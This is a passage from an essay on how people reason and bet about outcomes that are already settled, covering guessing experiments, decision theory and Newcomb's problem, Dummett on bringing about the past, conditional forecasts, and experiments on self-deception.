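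They admit there is little direct evidence for this, since they didn't measure how competent anyone felt. The stock bet is also a problem for the revised hypothesis, because people preferred to bet on tomorrow's price even though they weren't responsible for either day's price. An illusion of control would also produce the same pattern, because someone who has already guessed red may feel able to pick the red pen. Harris and colleagues discount this explanation because people who threw real dice didn't show the illusion, but picking a pen is more deliberate than throwing a die.

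Children preferred to guess after the outcome was fixed, no matter who picked the pen, probably because they imagine an answer and then treat it as knowledge. Harris and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which 5- and 6-year-olds had to catch an object that would come through one of two doors. Before chance had decided which door, 87% sensibly put mats under both, but only 43% did so once the object was hidden behind one of them.

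In *Imagining What Might Be*, Beck, McColgan and colleagues (2011) tested this explanation by making the object harder to imagine. Children who knew that a pom-pom would go behind a door preferred to guess after it was hidden, but those who heard only that "something" would go there had no preference.

### When someone else may already know

It can be perfectly sensible to avoid bets on past events, because the person on the other side may know the answer. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a sealed verdict is guilty, and a stranger offers you an even-money bet on guilty. If the stranger knows nothing, you should expect to make 20 cents for each dollar you stake. But a stranger who has seen the verdict will offer the bet only if it is not guilty. The offer is then a trace of the verdict and should lower your forecast. If a third of the people who might make such an offer have seen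 the verdict, and the rest would offer it regardless, the probability of guilty given the offer is

(0.6 × ⅔) / (0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4) = 50%

and the bet is worth nothing. If more of them know, you should expect to lose.

Chow and Sarin (2002), in *Known, Unknown, and Unknowable Uncertainties*, distinguish *unknown* uncertainty, where somebody may have the missing information, from *unknowable* uncertainty, where nobody can have it. They found that people liked bets with known probabilities best, then bets with unknowable ones, then bets with unknown ones. Missing information therefore bothers people more when somebody else might have it.

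But caution about informed opponents can't explain every result. In the pens game, neither the players nor the experimenter could see the circle until the screen came up, yet most adults who had picked their own pen still wanted to guess first. In Rowley's imagined game, nobody had seen the die either, and adults still preferred to guess before the throw.

In the stock bet, the player chose up or down on a randomly selected stock for a fixed prize, so the thousands of people who knew yesterday's price could not use it against the player. People may still prefer to bet on tomorrow's price out of habit, learned from bets where an opponent's knowledge did matter.

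It is also hard to convince everyone in an experiment that nobody knows the outcome. Harris and colleagues suspect that some players thought the experimenter had a secret way to tell the pens apart. That belief would have made guessing before the pick more attractive when the experimenter picked, and it might explain why those adults didn't show the preference for guessing afterwards that Robinson and colleagues had found. In Klusowski's lotteries, a computer drew the number, so people had less reason to worry about an informed opponent, and timing made no clear difference.

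### Knowable and random events

Fox and Ulkumen's distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty explains why a die that has been rolled but hidden can feel different from one that hasn't been rolled, even though the odds are the same. People treat uncertainty as epistemic when they think of a single case that is either true or false, such as whether the hidden die shows a six. They treat it as aleatory when they think of the range of ways similar cases could turn out. They tend to say "I'm 90% sure" when they see the uncertainty as epistemic and "there's a 90% chance" when they see it as aleatory.

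Whether an outcome is already settled affects how far people move their probabilities away from 50%. Someone who is confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should be nearly certain that France is larger. But someone equally confident that Norway's football team is slightly better than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a particular match.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, tested this in four studies:

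- 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games and rated how knowable some of the results were. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of knowability, their probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%.
- 205 people answered questions on 12 subjects, from the sizes of oceans to football matches. Subjects that people rated as more knowable got more extreme probabilities, with a correlation of 0.91.
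- 199 people compared the temperatures of American cities in the previous year. Their answers were 4.8 points more extreme for the average over the year than for an arbitrary day.
- 100 students first predicted a series of Xs and Os. Those who had instructions to look for a pattern later gave weather forecasts that were 2.9 points more extreme than those who heard that the series was random.

The last study is the least convincing. The pattern-seekers were expected to see the weather as more knowable, but their ratings were barely higher than the other group's (4.39 against 4.27), and the difference wasn't significant.

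Tannenbaum and colleagues also asked people how strong each option was, for example how warm each city is. They then fitted

odds of A over B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

where k is how sensitive a person's probabilities are to the evidence. In the temperature study, k was 2.17 for yearly averages and 1.53 for single days. If someone rates one city as twice as warm as another, those values give probabilities of 82% and 74% that it was the hotter one.

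More extreme probabilities made people neither reliably more accurate nor reliably less. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score separates into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Calibration error is low if, for instance, events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is high if the forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't.

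People who saw events as knowable had better resolution but worse calibration, and these effects roughly cancelled out. In the basketball study, the quarter of forecasts with the highest knowability ratings had a resolution of 0.070 and a calibration error of 0.008, compared with 0.039 and 0.002 for the lowest quarter. People were no better at picking the winner when they saw a game as more knowable. Seeing an event as knowable tended to help on easy questions, where people are usually too cautious, and to hurt on hard ones, where they are usually overconfident.

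### What this means for settled questions

If closure makes an outcome feel more knowable, people may become more certain about it without learning anything. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance just before the polls close. If closure raised k by the same proportion as moving from a single day's temperature to a yearly average, the forecast would rise to 77% before any votes were counted. If 70% was right, the higher forecast would worsen the expected Brier score only from 0.210 to 0.215, so the error would be hard to notice in the forecaster's record.

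Nobody in these four studies judged the same event before and after it was settled, so this is a prediction, not a finding. The temperature study comes closest because all its questions were about the previous year. But it shows that one settled question can feel more knowable than another, so whether an outcome is settled can't be the only thing that matters. The more extreme answers in that study were also partly justified, since a generally warmer city is more likely to have the higher yearly average than to be hotter on any one day.

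The formula for k shows how people could be both less willing to bet on a past event and too certain about it. With a fair die, no number has more evidence behind it than another, so the strength ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Dice experiments can therefore reveal discomfort about guessing, but not this kind of overconfidence. Election forecasters have polls, and a higher k exaggerates whatever lead the polls show. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found tentative evidence that seeing an event as knowable has more effect on people who think they know the subject well. So someone who knows little about a trial may avoid betting on its sealed verdict, while a court reporter may become too sure of it.

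One possible remedy is to think about similar cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 75 basketball fans for the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. The average answer was 72%, but 63% among fans whose question mentioned the teams' games on two other dates. Similarly, a reporter waiting for a sealed verdict could ask how often juries convict after similar trials, as well as what this jury has decided.

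### Using the difference in law

Legal scholars usually treat uncertainty as a single category, so that only the probability and size of a punishment matter. Guttel and Harel (2008), in *Uncertainty Revisited*, argue that lawmakers should also consider how people react to past and future unknowns. Citing the experiments on guessing, they argue that people are much more willing to bet on a future event than on a past one, even when the odds and payoffs are the same. They think policymakers can use this difference when they write legal rules, choose how to detect offenders and set sentences.

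A tax authority, for example, could choose whom to audit before people file their returns instead of afterwards. Suppose it picks 5% of taxpayers at random in both cases and keeps the list secret. With an early draw, a taxpayer who cheats is betting that their name is not already on the list, while with a late draw they are betting on a future event. If people dislike betting on the past, the early draw should deter more cheating at no extra cost.

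Guttel and Harel described the experimental findings as robust, but they wrote before most of the contrary evidence appeared. An early draw would encourage cheating if taxpayers behave like Schütze's students, who took more risk once the die had landed, but it would make no difference if they behave like Klusowski's online players. Those experiments used stakes of 20 cents to a few dozen euros and did not involve breaking the law, so a tax authority would need to test early and late draws on real taxpayers before relying on either.

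## Choosing an act when the outcome is already fixed

A taxpayer whose name may already be on a secret audit list has to guess whether it is there and also decide what to declare before finding out. Someone who only observes has an easier task, because the rival theories of rational choice give the same rule for observers, which is to update on any evidence, early or late, by its likelihood ratio. The theories differ only when the evidence is something the reasoner is about to do.

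Suppose voting has ended, officials are still counting, and a candidate is deciding whether to book a hall for a victory party. Winners book halls in 80% of cases and losers in 40%. A reporter who gave the candidate a 50% chance of having won should raise it to 67% on hearing that the candidate has booked a hall, or lower it to 25% on hearing that the candidate has decided against one. The candidate knows these figures too. Would it make sense to book the hall in order to have a 67% chance of having won instead of 25%?

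A *diagnostic action* is an act that someone chooses because it would be a sign of a good outcome, even though it does not cause that outcome. Choosing this way sounds foolish, but it is hard to explain why without giving up a plausible rule about decisions.

### Two ways to rank acts

*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. *Causal decision theory* ranks them by what they would bring about. Both average the value of the possible outcomes, and they differ only in the probabilities they use:

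V(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O | A) × value of O with A

U(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O | do(A)) × value of O with A

V is the evidential quantity and U is the causal one. Causal theorists define the probabilities in U in several ways, but they all reduce to P(O) when the outcome is already settled, because an act taken after that can't change it.

Suppose winning is worth $100,000 to the candidate, the hall costs $2,000, and the candidate hates parties. Then V is $64,667 for booking and $25,000 for not booking, while U is $48,000 for booking and $50,000 for not booking. Taken at face value, evidential theory implies that the candidate should book the hall, even though doing so wastes $2,000.

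Many defenders of evidential theory reject this conclusion because they think 67% and 25% are the right probabilities for the reporter but not for the candidate, who knows more. It is less clear that they can give this reply in the field's most famous example.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You see a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed you would take that box alone.

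| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note, Nozick gave no accuracy rate and only supposed that you have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Price uses a rate of about 99%, which gives:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

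V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So evidential theory recommends one box. For the causal calculation, let q be your probability that the opaque box is full. The contents don't depend causally on your choice, so q is the same for both acts:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The theories conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these prizes evidential theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

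Nozick, who favored taking both boxes, wrote that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is (quoted in *Newcomb’s Problem*, on the website Creature and Creator). In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favored taking two boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

### The argument for taking both boxes

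The case for two boxes is a *dominance* argument, meaning that one act comes out ahead in every possible state of the world:

1. The opaque box is already either full or empty.
2. Nothing you do now can change which it is.
3. If it is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
4. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.
5. If one act does better than another in every state, and neither act can change the state, you should choose the act that does better.

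Therefore you should take both.

Evidential theorists usually accept the facts about the boxes but reject the dominance rule at the end of the argument. Everyone agrees that dominance needs some restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Causal theorists conclude that dominance applies only if the acts don't *influence* the state, while evidential theorists conclude that it applies only if the acts aren't *evidence* about the state. The evidential restriction rules out dominance for the boxes, because the choice is evidence about what they contain.

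The evidential theorist can also divide the possibilities into two other states, "the prediction was right" and "the prediction was wrong". Taking one box then gets you $1,000,000 or nothing, respectively, and taking both gets you $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act is better in both states. Causal theorists answer that dominance settles a problem if it applies under at least one accurate description of it. Whether the prediction was right also depends on what you now do, so those states don't suit an argument about what your act can't affect.

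### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument for one box is about how people fare:

1. People who take one box make $990,000 on average, and people who take both make $11,000.
2. Anyone facing the boxes can know this beforehand.
3. It is irrational to choose an act if people who choose it foreseeably end up poorer than people who choose the alternative.

Therefore it is irrational to take both.

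Causal theorists accept the averages but object to comparing one-boxers with two-boxers, because most one-boxers had a full opaque box and most two-boxers did not. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who takes both boxes, complains to the one-boxer Erica that "you had more money in front of you!" Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers who had the same amount in the opaque box. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Price quotes, concludes that the rich one-boxer still "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000".

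David Lewis, also a two-boxer, concluded in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that a good enough predictor can ensure that irrationality is "richly pre-rewarded". The reward comes before the irrational act and isn't caused by it.

Chloe also reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Once you can see what is in the boxes, your choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so evidential theory, like causal theory, recommends taking both. The predictor will expect this, so anyone who follows evidential theory will usually find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind anyway would usually be a millionaire. If ending up richer proves that a person chose rationally, then following evidential theory is irrational too.

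An evidential theorist can answer that players in the transparent game see different things before they choose, whereas everyone facing an opaque box has the same information. The two sides then disagree about whether a fair comparison should hold constant the contents of the box or the chooser's evidence about them. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. Lewis regretfully decided that one-boxers could consistently deny even the moral about pre-rewards, and Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument can't settle the dispute.

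The two sides agree more about what to do before the predictor acts, when your character can still influence what goes in the box. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal theorist can therefore recommend becoming the sort of person who takes one box, while holding that the act itself is irrational once the money is in place.

### The tickle defence

The candidate's case is easier for evidential theory because we can ask why winners book more halls. Suppose the reason is that candidates see private surveys of voters, and that half of all candidates get strong results.

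| Private surveys | Probability of winning | Probability of booking a hall |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 85% |
| Weak | 10% | 35% |

These figures produce the booking rates the reporter uses, 80% for winners and 40% for losers. But the surveys screen off the booking. A candidate with strong surveys has a 90% chance of having won with or without a hall, so V is $88,000 for booking and $90,000 for not booking. With weak surveys, the values are $8,000 and $10,000. Evidential theory now recommends not booking, as causal theory does.

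The *tickle defence* extends this reasoning to people's knowledge of their own minds. Its name fits an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer. Smoking would be bad news, so a crude evidential theory would recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. But if the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, someone who feels the urge has already had the bad news, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. With T for the tickle, or urge,

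P(O | A and T) = P(O | T)

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that rational people always have something like a tickle. If they choose based on their beliefs and desires, any earlier factor can influence their choice only through those beliefs and desires. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the earlier factor from the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the choice would then give no evidence about what is in the box, and evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes.

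However, evidential theory favors taking two boxes only if the correlation almost disappears. Choosing one box would have to raise the probability of a full box by less than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1% of $1 million is $1,000.

Brian Skyrms modelled whether deliberation could remove the correlation between a person's act and the outcome. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why it did not fully do so in Skyrms's model. People in the model lean toward whichever act currently looks better, and the correlation vanishes only as they become certain what they will do. Someone who starts out undecided sees a strong correlation and leans toward one box. As they become surer, the correlation weakens until the two acts look equally good. Their inclination then stops changing, which leaves them almost certain to take one box but not fully decided.

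Huttegger objects that a person whose choice is still correlated with the boxes' contents has stopped thinking too early, because they could learn more by reflecting. In Huttegger's version, reflection keeps weakening the correlation even while taking one box and taking both look equally good. People may lean toward one box for a while, but they eventually choose both. This reconciles evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, provided that reflection can uncover everything the choice would reveal.

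Sometimes it can't. Lewis pointed out that some people can't tell how strong their own desires are before they act, or act on something other than beliefs and desires. The predictor may also know more about how you decide than you do, perhaps from a brain scan. Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail then, but adds that such people don't see themselves as acting purely on their own reasons, which is awkward for causal theory too. (The defence also fails if an example simply stipulates a correlation with no mechanism behind it, though it is hard to have reliable intuitions about such cases.)

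The failure can be ordinary. Suppose the candidate hasn't seen the surveys but has unconsciously picked up on the cheerfulness of advisers who have. That cheerfulness might make the candidate inclined to book the hall, but the candidate can't be sure how much of the inclination comes from it. If actually booking would still raise the probability of victory by more than two percentage points, evidential theory recommends paying for the hall. Causal theory doesn't, and its advice seems clearly better here, because the candidate's reason to be more hopeful isn't a reason to spend the money.

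### Dummett on bringing about the past

All this assumes that trying to influence a finished event is a mistake. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett asks what exactly the mistake is. He imagines hearing on the radio that a ship carrying his son sank two hours ago with few survivors, and at once praying that his son did not drown.

Dummett had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians consider such a prayer blasphemous, because it asks God to do the impossible and change the past. He thinks they misunderstand the prayer. The father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning, and a God who knows the future could have taken the prayer into account before it was made.

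The fact that the son is already either alive or dead isn't enough to show that the prayer is pointless. A critic might argue that if he has drowned the prayer can't work, and if he hasn't it is unnecessary. Dummett observes that fatalists used the same argument against going to air-raid shelters during the bombing of London. Either a bomb is going to kill you, in which case the shelter won't help, or it isn't, in which case you don't need one. Hardly anyone accepts that argument. Even if you are going to survive, you may survive *because* you go to the shelter.

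Dummett's other main example does not involve God. A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and take two days to return. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is already over. When people tell him that the last two days of dancing are useless, he replies that experience suggests otherwise. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results, and both times he fell ill himself and had to stop after four days, the young men turned out to have behaved badly.

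The chief can't easily dismiss one test, which is to dance after observers have returned and reported that the young men were cowardly. If he dances and the report is true, dancing doesn't guarantee bravery. If he inexplicably can't move his legs, then past bravery makes dancing possible, and he is only finding out what happened. But the results might instead support him, because he might usually manage to dance and the observers might often turn out to have lied.

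In that case he would have to give up something else. Dummett concludes that nobody can go on holding all three of these beliefs:

- The act makes it more probable that the earlier event happened.
- The agent can perform the act or not, as they choose.
- The agent can find out whether the earlier event happened independently of whether they intend to perform the act.

Most of us would abandon one of the beliefs about the act before we gave up the idea that we can check the past. But Dummett knows of no argument that would force a person to make that choice if experience really supported the chief. Brian Garrett goes further in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past* (2016), arguing that intentionally bringing about the past makes sense even without limiting what the agent can know.

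Dummett's test is easy to apply to elections and sealed verdicts. Candidates who have seen the final count and lost could still book halls, and they would still have lost. Booking halls correlates with winning because of how candidates normally decide to book, and the correlation would disappear if they booked at will. The test is also a good way to tell a sign from a means, because if people can produce the sign when they know that the outcome went the other way, producing it is not a way to bring the outcome about.

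### Defining causes by what a decision indicates

Price thinks philosophers created the conflict by separating causation too sharply from evidence, and supports this with a puzzle for Lewis. You may bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if you correctly pick heads or $50 if you correctly pick tails. A reliable crystal ball shows that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Lewis held, as an exception to the Principal Principle, that such news should override the known chance. A bet on tails is then worth $49.50 on average and a bet on heads $1, so you should bet on tails.

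Adding the option of not betting reverses the advice, even though nobody would take that option, since the bet is free. The news concerns what happens *if you bet*, so betting now provides evidence about the outcome, and Lewis's causal theory requires you to ignore evidence that your own act provides. The probability of heads therefore returns to 50%, which makes a bet on heads worth $50 and a bet on tails worth $25, so you should bet on heads. Lewis admitted he had no firm views about foreknowledge of chance events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bales and J. Dmitri Gallow have since argued that causal theory can deal with such cases on its own.

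Price defines causal dependence by its role in decisions. B depends causally on A if an expert, reasoning from the agent's position, would treat A as evidence for B when deciding whether to do A. By this definition, the choice in Newcomb's problem affects the contents of the box, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box. People who find backward causation too strange can keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but Price thinks they should still take one box, just as Lewis would follow the crystal ball rather than the chance. In the smoking case, Price relies on something like the tickle defence. From the smoker's own point of view, the choice isn't evidence about the gene, so there is no reason to quit.

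Price therefore disagrees with causal theorists mainly about cases with near-magical predictors. In those cases, a question that is settled for everyone else would remain open, in a sense, for the person whose act the predictor foresaw. For a board vote or a sealed verdict, Price's definition leads to the same choice as the ordinary one.

In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes also ties causes to evidence, but reaches a more conventional conclusion about the past. On this account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. Taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry because her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will. This explains why it is useful to know about causes, since we then know which decisions would be good evidence that we will get what we want.

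A diagnostic action is much weaker evidence of B when someone takes it "for the sake of B". Winning candidates book halls because they expect to need them. Someone who books a hall for the sake of having won belongs to a different group, whose members are much less likely to have won, so the 67% doesn't apply.

Fernandes argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for past outcomes they may seek, and traces this to physical asymmetries between past and future. That would explain why we control the future but not the past. It also means that nobody who deliberates properly could treat taking one box in Newcomb's problem as evidence that the box is full. But Newcomb's predictor foresees even careful deliberation, so a one-boxer will ask why the resulting decision isn't evidence of what the box contains. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts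 as proper deliberation.

### Ahmed's defence of evidential theory

The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks evidential theory is right as it stands. In a line that *Newcomb University* quotes, Ahmed writes that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us and fire will burn us. Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* argues that when we choose, we should care only about what our acts indicate, whether or not they cause it.

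One of Ahmed's objections to causal theory uses determinism instead of a predictor. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, a 2013 article by Ahmed describes a case in which causal theory violates the principles that motivated it. Ahmed argues that defenders of the theory can avoid this result only by holding that free choice is incompatible with determinism.

A bet on the distant past illustrates the difficulty. Suppose you are certain that the world is deterministic, and you must choose between two bets on whether the state of the world a million years ago determined that you would now take Bet 2.

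| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether the proposition is true or false, and you can't affect the state of the world a million years ago, so by the dominance rule you should take Bet 1. But the proposition is false if you take Bet 1, so you are certain to lose $1, whereas you are certain to win $1 if you take Bet 2. This is a better case for evidential theory than Newcomb's problem, because a causal theorist can't complain that people who take Bet 2 were luckier in what they faced, since nobody could ever have won the $10.

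The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causal theorists who would amend their theory to cope with determinism and others, including Joyce, who defend it against Ahmed's objection. It also notes that some of Ahmed's other objections assume a controversial principle about how to evaluate sequences of choices.

Ahmed has also criticized causal theory for giving unstable advice. In an example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man in Damascus knows that Death will be waiting for him at midnight, either there or in Aleppo, and has probably predicted where he will go. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that he would be safer in the other. He could toss a coin if Death can't predict how it will land, but philosophers have not agreed on a general solution.

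### Is causal information indispensable?

If the tickle defence works, evidential theorists can often match causal theory's advice without mentioning causes. Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (*Ergo*) that they still can't match causal theory's reasoning. The argument concerns ordinary situations, without predictors or genes, in which the best act has no influence on the outcome.

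For example, suppose half of the patients with some illness receive a harmful drug. Of those who take it, 40% recover, and of those who don't, 60% recover, so 50% recover overall. A sensible doctor would reason that the drug does harm and doing nothing has no effect, so doing nothing is better. But judged by conditional probabilities, doing nothing seems to have an effect, because it raises the probability of recovery from 50% to 60%.

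Choosing different numbers won't help. The outcome's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under each act, so if one act leaves the probability at the average, either every act does or some other act raises it above the average. An evidentially neutral act can therefore never be the single best way to get the outcome. The evidential theorist also can't fix the problem by accounting for a hidden common cause, as in the smoking case, because there needn't be one.

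Evidential theorists can reply that their theory still recommends the right act, since 60% is more than 40%. Vassend answers that a theory of rational action should also capture the reasons for an act. People often have no precise probabilities and decide by this kind of inference. And if evidential theorists may use causal reasoning to set their probabilities, the theories no longer differ. The argument is therefore more convincing about how people should reason than about what they should do.

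It is still useful for settled questions, because nothing done after closure can change the outcome. A candidate who understands this can decide against booking the hall without knowing how often winners book one or what the private surveys found. An evidential theorist would have to work out both first.

### Conditional forecasts read as advice

Forecasters often answer questions like "if the firm calls a press conference, did the trial succeed?" Suppose a drug trial has finished, the firm knows the result, and outsiders put the probability of success at 50%. If firms call press conferences after 60% of successes and 15% of failures, the forecast should be 80% if there is a press conference and 32% if there isn't.

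These forecasts are good for an investor but useless as advice about the trial to a chief executive deciding whether to call a press conference, because the patients have already recovered or not. When an outcome is settled, two conditional forecasts differ only because the act is evidence about the outcome, not because it affects it. The difference would also shrink if executives tried to exploit it, since firms with failed trials would start calling press conferences too.

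Questions whose outcomes are still open are harder, because a conditional forecast can mix the effect of an act with evidence about why someone chose it. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success without a grant, and a grant is equally likely to add two percentage points or ten. A foundation pays only if a study shows that the effect is large. The correct forecast is then 30% with a grant and 20% without. This suggests that grants add ten points, but a grant made without the study would add only six on average.

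FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an undated post by a company that sells AI forecasts, has a more dramatic example. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 was asked how likely it was that an AI-caused event would do more than $1 billion in damage. It said about 62% if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model explained that Congress would hardly pass such a law, which it gave a 1.5% chance, unless some shock had happened first. The shock would account for both the law and the damage. On that explanation, the forecasts don't imply that passing the law would make the damage nearly eight times as likely.

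FutureSearch proposes that conditional forecasts can serve as advice under four conditions: one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. It then asks its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room and influencing the decision, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. This is close to asking for P(O | do(A)) in plain language. The company says its approach comes from practical experience rather than theory, and that it has not fixed the example about the pause.

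Some of the conditions matter more than others. A chief executive may be the only person deciding, may have to decide today, and can't take back a press conference. Even then, the forecast could jump to 80% if the forecaster doesn't know what the executive knows. If the executive supplies the trial result along with the question, the gap disappears, just as the hall stopped being evidence to a candidate who had seen the surveys.

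## Experiments in which people act to get good news

People in experiments have done much the same thing as someone who books a hall in order to have won an election. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the best-known studies of such diagnostic actions, one about heart disease and one about voting.

### The cold-water test

The first study was about an outcome that is settled at birth. Its 38 undergraduate participants thought they were helping to study how rapid changes in temperature affect the heart rate after exercise, according to the Stanford University News Service. Each student held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until the pain became too much. An experimenter then told them that some people have an inborn heart condition that makes them die younger, and showed them charts of life expectancy with and without it. Half the students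 heard that people with healthy hearts can tolerate more cold after exercise, and the other half heard that they can tolerate less. Everybody then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put an arm back in the water.

Students who thought higher tolerance was the good sign held out an average of about 12 seconds longer than they had the first time. Those who thought lower tolerance was the good sign gave up about 8 seconds sooner. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the students as cheating on their own diagnosis.

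Practice, numbness or a wish to look tough would have affected both groups in the same way, but the two groups moved in opposite directions. The students might still have wanted to look healthy to the experimenters, which would produce the same pattern without anyone fooling themselves.

The students' later statements make it less likely that they were only putting on a show, since we would then expect all of them to distrust the result. Most denied that they had tried to change their tolerance, and the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis.

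The students who admitted trying were right to be sceptical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tolerance rises after exercise in 60% of people with healthy hearts and 20% of people with unhealthy ones when nobody tries to influence it. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a rise should take someone from a 50% probability of a healthy heart to 75%. But if everyone can hold out longer by trying, and does, a rise is equally probable with either kind of heart. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

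### What did the deniers believe?

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance consciously believed that they hadn't tried, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had.

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, grants that the students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the hidden belief. We can explain what the students did by supposing only that they wanted a healthy heart and thought a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. He compares them to Ann, who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love a successful lawyer. Ann sincerely believes that she just wants to be a lawyer, but her wish for love can influence her decision even if no part of her believes that it does.

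Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that something in the student's mind must track both the natural tolerance and the faked one, or it couldn't produce the right change. That seems correct, but a process can track a difference without the person believing anything about it. Mele makes a similar point about an earlier experiment, in which people failed to recognize recordings of their own voices although their skin reacted as if they had.

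Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a case that is harder to explain away, a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When there was no target, he searched for a while before hesitantly saying so. When there was a target on his left, he also said there was none, but much faster, as though he had seen it and knew there was no point in searching elsewhere. The case shows that the speed of a person's answer can conflict with its content, but one patient with brain damage is little evidence about what healthy students believed.

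The dispute over the hidden belief hardly affects how to judge the students' reasoning, because on either account they treated the change in tolerance as something that had happened to them, and so gave it too much weight as evidence.

### Paying for relief

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec have a mathematical model of this behavior, which builds on earlier work by Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec. They call it *self-signalling*. Let θ be a trait that matters to a person but that they can't observe directly, such as the type of heart they have, and let x be an act. Then

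total utility of x = u(x, θ) + λ × [sum over possible traits of v(θ) × P(θ | x)]

Here u is how pleasant or unpleasant the act itself is, given the person's actual trait; v is how good or bad it would feel to discover each possible trait; and λ is the weight the person gives to those feelings.

Suppose that discovering a healthy heart is worth 100 units and an unhealthy one 0, and that λ is 0.4. With the numbers above, the probability of a healthy heart is 75% after a rise in tolerance and 33% without one. The 42-point difference is worth 0.4 × 42, or about 17 units, so a student will put up with as much as 17 units of extra pain to produce a rise.

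The second part of the formula resembles evidential decision theory but differs from it because the student in the model wants to *feel* healthy, and holding an arm in cold water can cause that feeling. Even a causal theorist can't object to accepting half a minute of pain for an evening of relief. Doing so is a mistake only if the student wanted a better heart, or if false reassurance later does harm, for example by keeping someone with a heart condition away from a doctor.

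The relief depends on the student not noticing the effort. But in the model, self-deception can continue even when people recognize it. Suppose the student knows that everyone in this position tries to hold out longer, and that 90% of people with healthy hearts succeed, as do 80% of the others. Success now raises the probability of a healthy heart only from 50% to 53%, but failure would still lower it to 33%. The student may therefore keep going just to avoid bad news.

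Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think people make some optimistic statements for this reason. They describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years' work, who announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, or she may have known it was unlikely and needed to say it anyway.

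In one experiment, people repeatedly judged how well they were doing in a competitive task. These judgments could make people feel more likely to win but couldn't improve their performance. Financial incentives changed how much people deceived themselves. Those who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident, presumably because they hadn't noticed they were doing it.

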